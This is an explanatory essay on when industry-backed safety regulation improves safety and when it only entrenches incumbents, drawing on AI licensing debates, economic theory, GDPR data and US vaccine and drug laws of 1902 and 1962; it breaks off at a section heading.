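# When safety regulation that dominant AI firms welcome improves safety, and when it only protects them

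## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Safety regulation costs companies money, yet large ones often support it and sometimes ask for it. Economists have disagreed for half a century about why. Some think these companies want rules that will hurt their competitors more than themselves. Others answer that a company can earn more when customers trust the market and accidents are rare, so its interests match the public's, at least for a while. The debate extended to artificial intelligence in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a US Senate subcommittee to require companies like his to obtain a licence.

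According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was looser, suggesting "licensing or registration" for models above a threshold of capability. Altman also told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers. The agency could set the threshold by the computing power that goes into a model or by what the model can do, which Altman thought was harder but more accurate.

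Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman and also favoured licensing, warned the same senators of regulatory capture, in which rules achieve little but require so much paperwork that only big companies can cope. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argued more bluntly in an opinion piece for Econlib that training a large model already takes capital that few firms have, and that requiring a licence as well would let OpenAI reduce competition by government order instead of by improving ChatGPT. Their only evidence of motive is that OpenAI has investors to pay, and they do not discuss Altman's request for lighter treatment of smaller developers. That lighter treatment weakens their charge but does not refute it, because a leading firm has most reason to fear the competitors that are about to grow too large to qualify for it.

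### Capture and entrenchment

People in this dispute often conflate two different complaints. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers a rule or a regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. Entrenchment is the lasting protection of incumbents (firms already established and dominant in a market) from competition, whether or not anyone intended it.

Capture can happen without entrenchment. Suppose every food processor lobbies the inspectorate to halve its visits, and the inspectorate agrees. The industry's lobbying has left the public worse off, but it has not shut out any competitor, and cheaper compliance may even let new firms in. Entrenchment can also happen without capture, when a legislature passes a costly rule for good reasons, perhaps over the incumbents' protests, and small firms cannot afford to comply. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter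 has modelled a drug regulator that ends up favouring established firms even though no firm has captured it.

Market data can reveal entrenchment, but to establish capture, a critic also has to show what the industry did and that the rule would otherwise have served the public better. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, blurs this distinction when it argues that a coalition of sincere safety advocates and profit-seeking firms produces the same result as direct lobbying. The result for competitors may well be the same, but whether the public is worse off depends on how much the rule improved safety.

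### Three accounts of self-interest

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can do things no company can, such as pay subsidies, keep out new entrants, restrict substitute products and fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Customers lose from the bargain but rarely fight it, because the stakes are so unevenly spread. A rule that moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms costs each customer $2 and brings each firm $20 million, so only the firms will hire a lobbyist.

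Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced little competition from trucks. Road quality also mattered, but competing interests explained the pattern better than engineering alone. Stigler also expected industries to prefer barriers to entry, such as licences, over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. The R Street Institute adds two reasons to expect the problem in AI: officials depend on the companies for technical knowledge, and entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have no lobby.

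Stigler's theory does not easily explain why sincere moral campaigns accompany so many rules. Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, offered an explanation in the 1980s that he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists wanted the law to forbid liquor sales on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers had the money. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied this to Altman, who appeared to fill both roles by warning of catastrophe while leading a firm that could help write the standards everyone else would have to meet. Yandle conceded that Altman's appeal for regulation might be altruistic and that nobody could know. The theory explains why a law passes and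 lasts, but not whether it works, and a law that bootleggers support may still reduce drunkenness as the Baptists hoped.

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can profit from a rule that it too must obey. A dominant firm gains from an industry-wide cost increase if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the large firm's cost per unit and $4 to its small rivals' cost, and the price customers pay rises by $3. The large firm earns $2 more on each unit it still sells, and gains overall unless its sales fall too far. It can gain even if its rivals stay in business, and it need not sell at a loss in the hope of later profits, as it would in a price war. The economist Oliver Williamson had described in 1968 how large mechanised coal mines could benefit from a high industry-wide union wage,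 because small mines used more labour per ton.

### What a firm gains from a rule

These ideas fit into one line of accounting. For a firm deciding whether to support a rule:

*Gain = revenue from weaker rivals + revenue from greater customer trust + accidents and liability avoided − own compliance cost*

Both revenue terms are net of the cost of earning the revenue. The term for rivals grows with the fixed compliance cost, which is a cost of obeying the rule that does not shrink for smaller firms. A safety team, an outside audit and required tests may cost much the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. For example, a rule might impose a fixed cost of $20 million a year on two firms that each make a 10% profit on their revenue.

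| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 40% |
| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Profit after the rule | $980 million | loss of $15 million |

If the small firm closes and its customers move to the large one, the large firm takes in another $50 million. If it keeps half of that, the $25 million more than covers its own cost of complying with the rule. The large firm can therefore profit from the rule when just one such rival closes, even if no one is safer.

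These figures depend heavily on how the rule is designed. If the cost scaled with revenue at 0.2%, the small firm would pay $100,000. If the duty began at $100 million in revenue, the small firm would pay nothing, and the large firm would have to gain at least $20 million from trust or avoided accidents for the rule to be worth supporting. The example also overstates the harm to some young AI companies that rely on investors' money, because a start-up with $50 million in sales and $2 billion in the bank can afford an audit.

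An outsider cannot observe these terms separately. Two firms might each face the $20 million cost. The first expects to gain $25 million, all of it from weakened rivals. The second expects to gain $15 million from more trusting customers and $10 million from avoided accidents. Both come out $5 million ahead, so both support the rule, and both will talk about safety when they testify. But the public loses from the rule in the first case and gains in the second. Opposition is just as hard to interpret, because a firm will fight even a very useful rule if its own costs are high enough.

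A firm may also back a rule that loses it money if it expects a harsher one otherwise. The R Street Institute notes that some AI companies support legislation because they expect something harsher if they stay out of the negotiations.

OpenAI's record shows how little a company's position on regulation reveals about its motives. Two years after the licensing proposal, Altman returned to the Senate. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that would not slow American firms in a race with China, and he barely mentioned safety, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). In June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject approvals before release and instead pay for testing by the Commerce Department, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, including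 evaluations that a model must clear before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Rivalry could explain these shifts, since an American licence does little to hold back a Chinese competitor and so became less valuable as Chinese models improved. Changing politics or a change in the company's view of the risks could explain them equally well.

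Support for a rule is better evidence when it comes from the firms that the rule would supposedly crush. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, answered critics by pointing out that challengers as well as leaders were asking governments to intervene. A small firm that wants a rule even though it expects to pay the full cost is probably not hoping to profit from the weakness of small firms.

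### How a rule can pay by making products safer

The other terms in the sum describe what might be called productive alignment, where a rule makes firms earn more by being safer. (This is unrelated to aligning AI models.) A rule can do this in several ways, each of which depends on a particular market failure.

Buyers may not be able to tell whether a product is safe. George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars, that hidden quality can drive good products off the market. Suppose a safe product costs $110 to make and is worth $130 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $60 and is worth $70. If buyers cannot tell them apart and think half are safe, they will pay at most $100, the average of the two values. At that price the maker of the safe product loses $10 a unit and leaves the market. Buyers work out that only unsafe products remain, and the price falls to $70. A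 trustworthy certificate would let the safe maker charge up to $130, so the maker would pay anything below $20 a unit to get one.

The remedy works only if the certificate distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that independent laboratories publish scorecards for AI models, like the nutrition labels on food, and Altman immediately agreed. Marcus also liked the idea but warned that if a model's training data included the test questions, or something close to them, a good score might reflect memory and be a poor guide for buyers to how the model would handle something new. Even a poor test would increase customers' trust, and companies would still earn more revenue as a result.

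An accident at one firm can also damage all the others. If ten equal firms share the $1 billion in lost business that follows a disaster, the careless firm bears only $100 million and will take only the precautions that a loss of that size justifies. All ten would do better if each had to take more. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Most of them were regional monopolies with few rivals, so fear of an accident at another utility is a more natural explanation than a wish to weaken competitors, though they surely also hoped to head off stricter federal rules.

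A careful large AI developer that worries about careless small ones will want the rule to bind small firms, but so will a large developer that only wants to drive them out of business. Exempting small firms removes the suspicion that the rule is meant to eliminate them, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an accident. Altman asked the senators for lighter treatment of small firms, while also telling them that a smaller model could still do great harm.

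Finally, competition can push firms to skip precautions they would all rather take. Suppose two developers each earn $10 million if both spend an extra month on testing, and $6 million if both skip it. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and earns $12 million while the other earns $3 million. Each earns more by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn $6 million. A rule that requires both to do the extra testing is therefore worth $4 million to each. The rule has to bind every competitor, so a foreign firm it doesn't cover can undermine it. Yandle's worry applies here too. Arrangements that bring competitors together under a regulator's supervision, such as "sandboxes" in which companies try out new products with officials, also show each company what the others are building, and companies that can agree to test longer may also make other agreements.

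### A game between a developer and its business customers

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) formalizes this logic of mutual commitment as a game between partners rather than competitors. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, a "specialist" adapts it to a use such as medical screening, and the two share the revenue.

The game runs in a fixed order. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, for the specialist, or for both. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then builds the technology to some safety level *b*₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level *b*₁, which cannot be lower. Either may walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version revenue is proportional to final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds,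 so every further step costs more than the last. With all constants set to 1 and *s* standing for the generalist's share of revenue, the payoffs are:

*Generalist: s·b₁ − b₀²*

*Specialist: (1 − s)·b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²*

If the split is fixed at half each and there is no regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875.

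Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety of 0.4, which the companies already exceed, and imposes the duty on the specialist alone. The generalist can then do nothing about safety and rely on the law to make the specialist do the work. Raising safety from 0 to 0.4 costs the specialist 0.16 of its 0.2 revenue, so it stays in business with 0.04. The generalist earns 0.2, more than before, and the rule has lowered final safety from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. Laufer and colleagues call this result backfiring, and prove that some such weak floor exists for every split in which both companies get a share.

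Their other result is the opposite. Suppose a regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and a final level of 1 from the specialist. Each company then pays 0.25 and receives 0.5, so each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and safety doubles. A non-binding agreement could not achieve this. Once the generalist had built to 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25 and stop at 0.75. It would earn 0.3125 and leave the generalist with 0.125, less than the generalist would earn without any deal. The generalist would expect this and not invest. A binding rule prevents the specialist from stopping short, so both companies would pay to have it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why real firms call for regulation.

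They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a richer game, in which companies also invest in performance, and found both effects under three different theories of bargaining. But the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Customers pay for safety in proportion to how much of it they get, which Akerlof's buyers cannot do. The regulator measures safety perfectly and always enforces the floor, and nobody lobbies it. The general theorem on mutual benefit covers only small increases above what the companies would do anyway, and a floor set too high makes one of them withdraw. Most importantly, the model contains no rival developers, so it cannot show whether a rule that pleases both partners also keeps a third company out.

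In the model, the generalist profits most obviously from a weak rule that falls on its customers, which is a reason for caution when a developer asks for its customers to be regulated. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. Her position was respectable and close to the European Union's approach at the time, but in the model a weak version of it raises the developer's profit and lowers safety.

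### A measured rise in concentration

Few studies directly measure a rule's effect on competition. One of the better ones, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), examines how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host video. The GDPR, which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

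Their sample included more than 27,000 sites, taken from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded every vendor the page contacted. They did this once just before the deadline and 13 more times up to early December. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It approaches 0 in a market of very many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 under monopoly. The index does not change if every firm shrinks by the same percentage, so a rise means small vendors shrank by a larger percentage than big ones.

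One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and the index had risen 17%, from 146 to 171. The index for advertising vendors rose more, from 348 to 436. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of the two, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration among vendors fell slightly. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), has the same 15% and 17% figures.

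By the end of 2018 the overall concentration index was back where it started. Of the four largest categories, only advertising remained more concentrated, by about 6%, though several much smaller ones, such as security, also stayed above their starting level. Entrenchment has to last, so it fits poorly with the result for the market as a whole. But the rebound is hard to interpret. Regulators fined no one in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have stopped worrying. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also reached foreign sites with European visitors, and they had only one observation from before the deadline. They therefore trust the one-week change much more than the later figures. They counted how many sites used a vendor and did not observe prices or revenue. Even at its peak, the overall index was far below 2,500, the level at which American regulators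 then considered a market highly concentrated, although some narrower categories were well above it.

In the worked example above, small firms fail because of a fixed cost. Here, concentration rose because of customers' choices. Websites were themselves liable for fines, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they kept the vendors they considered better or legally safer. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without tools for asking visitors' consent, which also suggests that the websites' choices caused the rise, rather than their visitors'. Greater customer trust and weaker rivals are separate terms in the firm's calculation, but here they were largely the same revenue. If hospitals and banks respond to AI rules in the same way, exempting small developers from the paperwork will not protect them, because their customers will still prefer a well-known supplier that their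 lawyers consider safe.

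## Vaccine and antitoxin makers and the US licensing law of 1902

In 1902 Congress required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to obtain a federal licence. The largest makers wanted this law and very probably started it, when frightened parents were refusing their products.

At the time, smallpox vaccine came from calves that makers had infected with a milder, related virus. To make diphtheria antitoxin, they injected a horse with the poison that diphtheria bacteria produce, waited for its blood to form a substance that neutralized the poison, and bottled serum from the blood. A dirty stable or a sick animal could contaminate either product with other germs or poisons.

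The St. Louis health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin on a small budget, with a part-time bacteriologist and a janitor. One of its horses, Jim, developed tetanus in early October 1901, days after giving blood. The staff should have thrown the serum away, but someone labelled it with the date of an earlier bleeding. Because older stocks had run out, the department distributed it without first testing it on guinea pigs. Thirteen children died of tetanus. In Chicago, deaths from diphtheria rose by a third that November as parents refused antitoxin.

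In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people contracted tetanus that autumn after smallpox vaccination. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, put the deaths at nine, while other accounts give eleven. Almost all the vaccine came from H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia, one of the two leading manufacturers. The local board of health found no contaminated vaccine and concluded that germs had entered the wounds when the scabs came off. Many doctors still suspected the vaccine, and nobody settled the matter. Milton Rosenau, who ran the federal Hygienic Laboratory, tested several makers' vaccines and told New York doctors in February 1902 that he had found heavy bacterial contamination.

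As far as anyone knows, small private companies caused neither disaster. A city laboratory made the St. Louis serum, and the suspected source of the Camden disaster was a market leader.

### What the law required

The Biologics Control Act, which President Theodore Roosevelt signed on 1 July 1902, covered vaccines, serums, antitoxins and similar products. Nobody could sell them across state lines or in the District of Columbia unless the Treasury, acting through what became the Public Health Service, had licensed the place that made them. Makers had to renew the licence every year, admit federal inspectors, and print the licence number and an expiry date on the label. According to FDA's *CBER Vision Newsletter* (2002), the District's health officer, William Woodward, told the House that examining the finished product was not enough to control these products, and that inspectors also had to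 see where they were made.

The Act set no standards of purity or potency, so officials added them by regulation. In 1905 the Hygienic Laboratory began supplying a standard, requested by the manufacturers, for measuring the strength of diphtheria antitoxin. A tester mixed toxin with varying amounts of antitoxin from a batch, injected the mixtures into guinea pigs, and found how much antitoxin kept them alive. From 1906 makers had to test every lot of smallpox vaccine for bacteria, with a special check for tetanus. Wider rules on manufacturing followed in 1909. Officials also bought products on the open market and tested them. A maker whose product failed had fifteen days to correct the fault before it risked suspension.

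The law had a large gap because it covered only trade between states, with foreign countries and in the capital. The St. Louis health department, which supplied its own city, would not have needed a licence.

### Who asked for it

Official histories usually credit doctors with initiating the 1902 law. Parascandola, in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*, wrote that the Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed it with the Hygienic Laboratory's cooperation, and Junod also credits the society. The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded in the 1980s that the large manufacturers had initiated it, though he cited no document. The Public Health Service's papers on the bill are missing from the archives, so the case for Liebenau's view is circumstantial, though strong.

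John Spooner, one of four Republicans who ran the Senate and usually opposed regulating business, introduced the bill. It went to the committee on the District of Columbia, an odd place for a law on national trade. The committee's chairman, James McMillan of Michigan, had already lobbied for Parke-Davis, Mulford's main competitor, based in Detroit. In 1899 he had told the agriculture secretary that he leaned towards the company's view that the department should no more hand out free animal serum "than it should distribute pitch-forks". Congress passed the licensing bill in less than thirteen weeks without hearings or a floor debate. The Medical Society's statement of support mentioned St. Louis but not Camden, and mentioning Camden would have embarrassed Mulford. The omission may be innocent, since the cause was certain only for the St. Louis deaths.

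The companies had an urgent reason to act, because they feared that governments would take over their business. New York City had distributed antitoxin since January 1895, before any American company sold it, and other cities had followed. Mulford had sued several times to stop public production. After the deaths of 1901, the Boston Board of Health asked for Massachusetts to make its own smallpox vaccine, and in June 1902 the state board recommended free distribution. Federal inspection gave legislators another way to respond to the deaths. The companies accepted the cost of complying with it to avoid the much worse outcome of losing their business to governments.

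The companies also needed to win back their customers. *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902) records a December 1901 talk in which the physician W. R. Inge Dalton criticised New York's public manufacture of antitoxin and vaccine. Dalton found the distrust more alarming than the deaths, and agreed with a medical journal that far more children would die for lack of antitoxin unless doctors could demand a guarantee of its purity. On this point, the companies' interest coincided with the public's.

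The companies kept their part in the bill quiet, perhaps because a government seal reassures buyers less if they know that the sellers asked for it. Parke-Davis was franker in private, writing to the Public Health Service on 9 August 1902 that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us". Soon after the Act passed, it proposed requirements that included expert scientists, a veterinarian, modern sanitary buildings and thorough tests before release. It could have been trying to restore confidence or to ruin competitors who lacked such staff and buildings. The evidence about Mulford is less direct and rests mainly on its interests. Mulford had fought the city laboratories in court, and after Camden it had more to gain than anyone from a federal licence.

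### Prices after the law

By January 1904 newspapers were accusing the antitoxin makers of forming a trust and raising prices. Parke-Davis and a smaller Detroit company, Frederick Stearns, denied it in letters that a Texas medical journal printed as *The Alleged Serum Trust* (1904). As part of its defence, Parke-Davis cited the federal licence, which officials could revoke for poor equipment or an unsatisfactory product. It also complained that Chicago's health department had played producers off against one another until they were selling it antitoxin at a loss. If that was true, competition had survived the first year or so of licensing.

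The price lists in the letters are more revealing than the denials. They show that Parke-Davis sold two grades of antitoxin until 1 January 1904 and only one from then on.

| Package | Weaker grade, 1903 | Stronger grade, 1903 | Single grade, 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $1.50 | $2.25 | $2.00 |
| 2,000 units | $3.00 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| 3,000 units | $4.50 | $5.75 | $5.00 |

Parke-Davis called this a reduction, which it was for doctors who had bought the stronger grade. Those who had bought the cheaper grade now paid 11% to 33% more for the same number of units, though in a smaller injection and with a syringe included. Stearns dropped its own weaker grade on the same day, and its new prices matched those of Parke-Davis, as had its old prices for the stronger serum. Companies in a cartel would behave like this, but so might two neighbouring firms that watched each other closely.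 The licensing law may have made an agreement easier by keeping the number of sellers small, but nothing in the letters connects the law to an agreement.

Public competition declined in one respect when New York City stopped selling antitoxin outside the city in 1903, after more than four thousand doctors and druggists signed a petition asking it to leave the business. The Act did not require this, and the city kept making antitoxin for itself. Massachusetts expanded its public production in later years, and in 1913 North Carolina began making typhoid vaccine, later adding other products because commercial ones cost too much.

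### Producers and products after the law

Walter Wyman, the Surgeon General, described the first round of inspections in 1903. His officials visited ten plants, approving six and refusing four. Two of those refused corrected their faults and were inspected again. Several others closed rather than let the inspectors in. Eight American establishments ended up with licences. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* reports that four firms went out of business.

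Nobody has a good figure for how many vaccine makers there were before the law. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a list of the 14 best-known "vaccine farms" of 1897, most of them small businesses with a stable and an operating room. Many others came and went. The paper also counts 13 licences by 1903, two of them foreign. The remaining 11 exceed Wyman's count of eight American establishments, possibly because the paper's count is from later in the year. Some farms were probably failing already. Parke-Davis and Mulford both began making smallpox vaccine in 1898, with trained bacteriologists and national sales, and would have taken customers from local doctors with a few calves whether or not Congress acted. The epidemic of 1901 must also have attracted producers who would have left once demand fell.

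After this first clearance, the number of producers seems to have held steady. The first published list of licences, from 1904, included eight makers of smallpox vaccine, and Esparza and colleagues list eight for 1912. The eight in 1912 included New York City's health department and the Fluid Vaccine Company of Milwaukee, which was more or less a one-man operation that had grown out of a vaccine farm. The Cutter Laboratory of California sold its first smallpox vaccine in 1904, and a new company in Washington entered the market around 1911. So small firms could still operate under the law, and new ones could still enter the business.

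Products became cleaner after the law. Reports from the Hygienic Laboratory describe a large fall in the bacteria found in vaccines. Before the law, contamination often left people with arms so sore that they could not work for days or weeks, and afterwards this became unusual. Rosenau and John Anderson, who wrote the reports, ran the programme in succession and had an interest in praising it. Manufacturing methods were also improving, and there was no unregulated group of American producers for comparison. But the officials were testing products bought on the open market, and general progress alone probably does not explain such a large fall so soon after inspections began.

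Officials at first believed they had no power to refuse a licence to a clean product that did not work. They licensed a long series of tuberculosis treatments, none of which cured anybody, and in 1909 a reviewer recommended a licence for serum from the kidney vein of a goat while admitting that he knew little about its value. The licence number on the label gave such products an advantage over ordinary patent medicines, even though officials warned doctors that it was no proof of value. Buyers could now trust that a vial was reasonably clean, but many must have assumed that its contents also worked.

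The manufacturers showed little interest in correcting this. In 1914 the Public Health Service sought explicit powers to set standards of purity and potency and to punish the sale of harmful products. The manufacturers' association opposed the bill, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because it wrongly believed the bill would let officials reject ineffective medicines. It later withdrew its objections, but the bill died in the Senate. According to the FDA, no regulation made evidence of effectiveness a condition for licensing new products until 1934.

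### A safety law or a cleared field

A defender of the 1902 law would say that a company that closed rather than admit an inspector probably had something to hide, and that a plant with ordinary faults could fix them and try again. A critic would answer that Parke-Davis was asking the government to require of all makers what Parke-Davis already had, a standard way to raise rivals' costs.

Matching Rosenau's bacterial counts to the firms that closed could show which explanation is right. If those firms' vaccine was dirtier than Mulford's and Parke-Davis's, the law removed dangerous producers. If it was just as clean, the inspectors were closing companies for lack of expensive buildings and staff. It would also help to know why officials refused each plant, what the repairs cost, and whether a large company with the same faults would have kept its licence.

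Without those records, the safety reading looks better supported. Small firms survived and new ones arrived, which would have been unlikely if the barrier to entry had been high. The large companies also had a self-interested reason to want inspections that worked, because the competitor they feared most was the government. In 1917 a federal health official told the manufacturers that if regulation failed, governments would make the products themselves. Another incident like the one in Camden would have strengthened the case for government production, whichever company was at fault.

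### The food and drug law of 1906

Ilyse Barkan argued in *Industry Invites Regulation* (1985) that business support also helped pass the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. But the food and drug industries were divided. Heinz, which was learning to make ketchup without chemical preservatives, wanted the law, and so did distillers of straight whiskey, whose competitors sold flavoured neutral spirit under the same name. Many patent medicine makers fought it because they did not want to declare alcohol and opiates on their labels. The law passed 25 years after the first bill was introduced. Spooner and Nelson Aldrich, another of the four Senate leaders, began holding up the legislation in June 1902, the month the Senate passed the vaccine bill.

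The 1906 Act was also milder than the 1902 law. It banned adulterated and mislabelled goods and left officials to prosecute offenders, so a new company needed no licence to start selling. Ordinary drugs did not need approval before sale until decades later. Vaccine makers had accepted much closer supervision with much less fuss. Unlike food companies, they had to worry that a state such as Massachusetts would make their products itself.

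## Drug approval since 1962 and the fees companies pay for it

In 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, makers of ordinary drugs first had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. They did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

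Unlike the vaccine makers of 1902, the large drug manufacturers did not ask for this law, and they fought much of it. The largest of them still seem to have profited from it.

### What the manufacturers opposed and accepted

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened an inquiry into drug prices in 1959. Wilkening (2021) reports that his hearings revealed margins above 70% at most manufacturers and a markup of 1,891% over cost on the steroid prednisone. Penicillin V cost $18.00 in Indianapolis, where it was made, and $10.75 in Australia. Kefauver blamed patents, and his bill would have made companies license a patented drug to competitors after three years for a royalty of at most 8%.

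The manufacturers hated this proposal most, and the Senate committee removed it. In June 1962 their lawyers met privately with committee and Kennedy administration staff, without telling Kefauver, to weaken the rest of the bill. A month later newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had held up the American sale of thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. According to the FDA, the drug was causing birth defects in Europe, Canada and elsewhere. Congress quickly strengthened the bill, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

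| Proposal | Position of the large manufacturers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licensing of patents | Opposed | Dropped |
| FDA judgement of whether a drug works | Opposed the FDA as judge between experts | Enacted, with a standard of evidence that partly met their objection |
| Stronger factory inspection and manufacturing standards | Largely accepted | Enacted |
| Generic names on labels and in advertisements | Opposed, and later sued over the detailed rule | Enacted, but the FDA softened the rule |

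The dispute over effectiveness was narrower than it sounds. Theodore Klumpp, a director of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association and a former medical director of the FDA, testified in June 1962 that it should be enough for qualified clinicians to have found the claimed effect, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes*. He objected to the FDA settling disagreements among scientists, which he compared to life under a totalitarian system.

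The final law moved partway towards Klumpp's position. It requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The Senate committee explained that a claim resting on such studies could stand even if other, equally reliable studies mostly contradicted it. So the industry lost the argument about who would decide, but it got a lower standard of proof than the "preponderance of evidence" it had feared. The FDA then interpreted the words strictly and defined a well-controlled study in detail. The manufacturers' association sued to stop it and lost.

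### Fewer new drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious attempt to measure the law's costs. He counted new drugs per year, separating new chemical entities (single compounds that nobody had sold before) from new combinations and versions of existing drugs.

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
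| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities fell about 60%, from an average of 42 a year before the 1962 Amendments to 16 after them. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many drugs a market of that size should have produced, and blamed the shortfall on the Amendments. He valued the missing drugs by what patients and their doctors would have paid for them. To test whether the law had at least kept useless drugs off the market, he looked at how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If many pre-1962 drugs had been worthless, their sales should have collapsed once doctors found out.

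Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of the economist Sam Peltzman, summarised his conclusions about the 1962 law. He found that it had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of ineffective ones. He estimated that weaker competition cost consumers another $50 million a year in higher prices, and that the net cost, in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, came to $300–400 million a year.

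Economists soon argued over Peltzman's method, beginning with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the journal that had published his paper. One weakness is that he measured a drug's value by its sales, so a useless drug counts as a benefit if doctors keep prescribing it. Congress had acted because doctors could not easily tell from their own practice whether a drug worked, since many patients recover anyway.

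The table's four-year averages also hide when the decline began. Yearly counts of new chemical entities peaked in 1959 and were already falling when the law passed. European countries had fewer new drugs in the 1960s too. Chemists may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, and thalidomide would have made companies more careful under any law. Not all the missing drugs were a loss, because many new products of the 1950s were slight variations on existing ones.

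### The harm prevented

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey kept it off the American market using the safety powers of 1938, though people often credit the 1962 law. The old law's main weakness was its control of drug testing. Thalidomide's American distributor had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an "investigational" drug, and many of the doctors kept no proper records. The 1962 Amendments required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and required researchers to get patients' consent in most cases. These rules probably prevented harm, though nobody can count how many patients they protected.

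The evidence on useless drugs is better. Congress applied the new standard to drugs that companies had been selling since 1938, and the FDA asked panels from the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with the rest undecided. One of the ineffective products was Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics made by Upjohn. The reviewers found no good evidence that the second antibiotic added anything, and it exposed patients to extra side effects. Upjohn, which was earning a good deal from Panalba, fought in court to keep selling it and lost in 1970.

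Nearly a third of the products failed the review, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that the market had already weeded out bad drugs. The review used a different test from Peltzman's. A drug failed if its maker could not supply adequate evidence, so some of the 1,051 may have helped people. But Panalba sold very well for more than a decade, so it would have passed Peltzman's test.

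Nobody has measured the two sides in the same units. The reviewers counted drugs, while Peltzman estimated dollar amounts that depend on what doctors believed. The law probably removed a lot of worthless medicine and also delayed or prevented some valuable medicine, but how much valuable medicine it delayed or prevented is still in doubt.

### Large firms and small firms

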